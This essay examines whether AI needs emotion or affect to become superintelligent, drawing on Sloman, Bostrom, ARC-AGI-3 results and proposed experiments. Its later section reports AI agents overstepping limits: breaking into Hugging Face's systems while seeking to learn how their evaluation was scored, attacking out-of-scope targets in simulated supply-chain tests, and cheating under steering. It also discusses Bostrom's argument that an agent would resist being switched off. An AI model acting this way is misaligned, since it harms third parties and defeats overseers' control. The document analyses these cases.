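*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) argues that emotion could be useful to a machine. Borotschnig proposes that the machine store an emotional tag with every event it remembers. When a new situation resembles an old one, the machine would combine the old tag with signals about its present needs to narrow down its actions. A delivery robot that once skidded on wet leaves would slow down at the next patch before calculating the risk. Borotschnig presents this as a thought experiment and has not tested it. The benefit would also depend on how little time the machine had, because a robot that could simulate every route in a millisecond would gain little from the tags.

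In their survey of artificial emotion, Li and colleagues say they think emotion is probably unnecessary for efficient tools but "likely indispensable" for a general AI that acts autonomously among people. They use "emotion" to mean a controlled system of internal drives and evaluations, and they don't claim that a machine would feel it.

The evidence that Li and colleagues cite only weakly supports that conclusion. In one comparison, a network that sorted its memories partly by emotion scored 51.1% on one set of recordings and 89.3% on another, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% for a version without emotion. But the task was to recognise people's emotions, which obviously favours a memory organised by emotion. In another study, emotional variables changed how fast a robot moved and how long it took to finish, but that doesn't mean it moved better. One result suggests a disadvantage, because an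 assembly robot that apologised and showed emotion took much longer to do the job, although people liked it more. Li and colleagues found no agreed measure for comparing emotional modules across tasks. They also said that nobody had yet implemented internal needs of the kind Damasio recommends, although the vulnerable network that Man, Damasio and Neven built in 2022 was arguably a start.

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman rejected the claim that intelligence requires emotion. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), he argued that the claim seems convincing only because "emotion" is ambiguous. If the word covers every goal and preference, the claim is trivially true, since nothing acts without some motive. If it means states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, such as panic, the claim is false, because panic often leads to worse decisions.

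Sloman thought disruptive emotions were a side effect of the alarm system that a robot with limited resources needs in a fast-changing world. The alarm system checks for a few urgent patterns and can interrupt everything else. Because it has to be fast, it is fairly crude and will sometimes interrupt for no good reason. He and Monica Croucher had argued in 1981 that such robots would inevitably be capable of emotional states, and he complained that readers took this to mean that robots need emotions.

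He found the same mistake in Damasio's reasoning about brain injury. Damage to the frontal lobes can impair both emotion and intelligence, but that may only mean that the two share some brain mechanisms, not that intelligence depends on emotion.

Sloman disagrees with Minsky and Picard less than he appears to. All three want a machine that can evaluate its situation and drop what it is doing when something urgent comes up. Minsky and Picard would call the mechanism for this emotional or emotion-like, while Sloman reserved the word "emotion" for some of the states it can produce.

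*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Its orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. An artificial mind could therefore be highly intelligent without caring at all about food, injury or its reputation. Its final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

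Such a machine would still have a reason to protect itself, because it can't finish counting if someone switches it off. Bostrom compares this with filling in a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. Jaeger and colleagues derive an organism's goals from its need to stay alive, whereas in Bostrom's account almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to keep existing.

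The orthogonality thesis therefore weakens one argument for affect, that a machine without bodily needs could have no real goals. It doesn't settle whether such a machine could become intelligent, because Bostrom assumes skill at planning, and step 3 of the argument is that this skill depends on affect.

### Games without instructions

A test of step 3 should put a machine somewhere unfamiliar and let it discover what matters. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this with video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the objective. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge helps very little. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. To make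 sure luck wasn't enough, the designers checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first.

According to the foundation, a player has to choose targets using "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". Anyone who thinks machines have no drives of their own would expect them to do badly. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%, although people could solve every game.

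The score depends on whether a player wins and how many actions it takes. *Schema* (2026), which evaluates another system on the 25 public games, explains that the benchmark compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, and later levels count for more. If people typically need 20 actions and a program takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 200, it gets 1%. A system that scores below 1% may therefore have solved some levels very inefficiently.

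Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is used for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Both scores are for the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

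| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as many outlets did. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

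Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With OpenAI's harness and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could solve the games.

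Missing affect is a poor explanation for the earlier failures, because the harness changed Astra's memory and nothing suggests that it gave Astra affect. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with Sol in July, which it reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

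A defender of step 3 could answer that the Standard harness tests the ability to select what to remember, which emotion helps people do. Li and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to remember an event better when their amygdala is more active during it. Perhaps Astra lost points in the Standard harness because it had no such signal for choosing which notes to keep. But Astra got nearly everything right in the harness that condenses a long history, which also requires deciding what to leave out.

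Practice is a more serious worry. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had trained models, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without being told it. Developers could likewise generate thousands of artificial games and train on those. The foundation tried to make every game unlike the others and unlike existing video games, which limits how much practice can help. The people it tested had presumably also had some practice from playing other games.

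### Mathematics, persuasion and robots

Mathematicians often describe their sense of which ideas are promising as a feeling, but machines have made rapid progress in mathematics without any known equivalent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. OpenAI also credits Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. To find such a proof, a system has to pick a few useful steps from an enormous number of possible ones. Mathematics suits machines, though, because a computer can often check an answer, and training can reward whatever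 judgement led to it.

Persuasion depends much more on other people's emotions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The AI may have won by producing relevant facts faster than a person can rather than by understanding its listeners better. Even so, one would expect a system without emotions to struggle with persuasion, and the result counts under Bostrom's definition however the system achieves it.

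Physical skill has been the weakest area, but it is improving too. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Astra scored 29.8% and the previous Fable 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also says, in an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model works from camera images and can control real robots on tasks it was never specifically trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has not explained what produced the improvement. Still, a general model beat most systems built specifically to control robots, which would be surprising if physical skill could only develop through having a body.

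### What explains the failures

AI systems still fail in ways that fit the claim that missing emotion and sensation would stop superintelligence. Each failure also has other possible causes, so the question is whether missing affect explains it better.

Models need far more examples than people to learn most things. The inefficiency lies in the training before a game, since Astra learned from less experience than a typical person within a single game. What a model learns during a game also stays in its notes and history unless developers train it again, whereas a person who burns her hand on a stove learns a lasting lesson at once. Affect could well contribute to that by marking the burn as worth remembering. But a child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, and people may have a better method of learning, as Sutskever suspects. Missing affect is a more plausible partial cause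 of this failure than of the others, but no evidence yet shows how much it contributes.

Research judgement is another weak point. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A defender of step 3 can easily explain this by arguing that scientists get bored with trivial findings and uneasy about ones that look too good, while an agent that feels neither will carry on to the end of a bad project.

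This explanation doesn't account for why the models excel at mathematics, which also requires judgement about what is worth pursuing. Training explains the difference better. The ARC Prize Foundation observes that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. A proof can be checked this way, but no program can reliably score whether a finding is worth publishing. Two papers are also very little evidence, and authors may judge someone else's approach to their own question harshly.

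Some agents have gone well beyond what their developers authorised. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

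Guilt or fear of getting caught might have stopped a person from doing what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, as one would expect from systems trained to get high scores. Adding emotion wouldn't necessarily help, because the kind of emotion-like state seems to matter more than whether there is one. The "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more, and the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

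Incompetence does not explain these incidents either. An agent that breaks into a company has to notice which of thousands of details will get it in, and the stronger model overstepped more often than the weaker one. Bostrom's thesis allows for this combination of high skill and unwanted goals. Missing restraint could still slow progress by making developers hold models back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

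### Are all benchmarks small worlds?

Jaeger and colleagues can answer the successes by arguing that every benchmark is a small world, so even a perfect score is no evidence about the large world outside. They would be right about ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize itself says that the games are tightly bounded, have closed-ended rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

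The games still count against Roli and colleagues' narrower claim that a robot can't recognise progress partway through a problem. Cracking coconuts with an engine block is hardly more open-ended than playing an unfamiliar game with no stated objective. A player that couldn't recognise progress would have to move aimlessly until it happened to win, but Astra finished in about half the moves people needed.

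Defenders of the small-world reply should say in advance what would count against it, so that it isn't just a way of discounting results. They could use a series of increasingly open-ended tests in which people and machines do the same job, such as running a community kitchen. In the most closed version, the menu, budget and measure of success are fixed. A more open version replaces the measure with a vague request to make the place work better. In the next, suppliers fail without notice, neighbours bring complaints and offers of help, and the cooks quarrel about something unrelated to food. After three months, independent judges who don't know which kitchens have a human manager assess the kitchens.

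If no algorithm can work out what is relevant, machines should fall further behind people as the test becomes more open-ended. If the gap stayed the same or shrank, that would be good evidence against that claim. Someone could still insist that the machine's goals weren't its own, but that objection would no longer be about what machines can do.

### Which kind of obstacle

Recent results don't support the claim that a lack of emotion and sensation would in principle stop machines from reaching superintelligence. They can't refute it either, because a limit might always lie beyond the level of ability tested so far. The claim depends on the argument that no formal model can capture life, but that argument doesn't identify a task that machines must fail.

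The claim that present methods can't get past the obstacle has become much weaker. In March 2026 a supporter could have pointed to ARC-AGI-3, where people solved every task and machines solved almost none. By September a newer model and better memory had removed that evidence. Open-ended research and long, loosely defined work may still be beyond present methods, but the kitchen test or something like it would have to show that machines stay behind people there.

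The evidence on cost is more favourable to the larger claim. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It also estimates that powering a human brain for one game would take less than a tenth of a cent of electricity. People do this work with far fewer resources, even though they take more moves. But the price of running a given model tends to fall, and nobody has shown that people use fewer resources because they have affect. Brains also differ from computer chips in their materials, how they store memories, and their hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

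### Experiments that could decide

To isolate the role of affect, researchers could compare machines that differ only in affect, since people and machines differ in many other ways. They would train several agents with the same design, data and computing power. One would have internal needs, such as energy and temperature, which generate a signal of how well things are going and can interrupt its current task. Another would receive the same readings as ordinary information, without that signal. A third would get signals and interruptions just as often, but at random. The third agent is needed because any interruption might help an agent that tends to get stuck.

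All the agents would then enter unfamiliar settings where something important happens unannounced, such as a slow leak in the next room. If the agent with needs noticed 60 of 100 such events and the one with plain readings noticed 50, chance could easily explain the difference. With 400 events each, the same percentages would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference.

Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with larger agents and more training to learn whether affect is necessary or only useful. If the agent without needs caught up after ten times as much training, affect would only save resources. If its performance levelled off below the other agent's however much training it received, present methods would have an obstacle, and engineers would know what to add. If the two agents never differed, Sloman would appear to be right. None of these results could show that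 the obstacle was one of principle, because another design without needs might still do better.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Man, Damasio and Neven compared their vulnerable network with an ordinary one, but only on classifying pictures. The memory network in Li and colleagues' survey had a matched version without emotion, but researchers tested it only on recognising emotions.

Steering would be an easier experiment, because it needs no new training. Researchers could add the "afraid" vector to an agent working through routine messages and see whether it gets better at spotting the few that report a danger. They would also have to count false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 messages report a danger, and the unsteered agent flags five of these and five harmless ones. If the steered agent flags eight dangers and 30 harmless messages, it may only have become more likely to flag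 any message. It has become more competent if it catches more dangers with no more false alarms, and if a random vector of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

The reverse experiment would test whether the agent overlooks more when its emotion vectors are removed. Khan and colleagues did this, but only on the task of judging the tone of tweets and film reviews. Anthropic's study of Claude did not measure whether steering helped the model notice what mattered. Other groups have already extracted emotion vectors from freely available models, so a university laboratory could run both experiments now.
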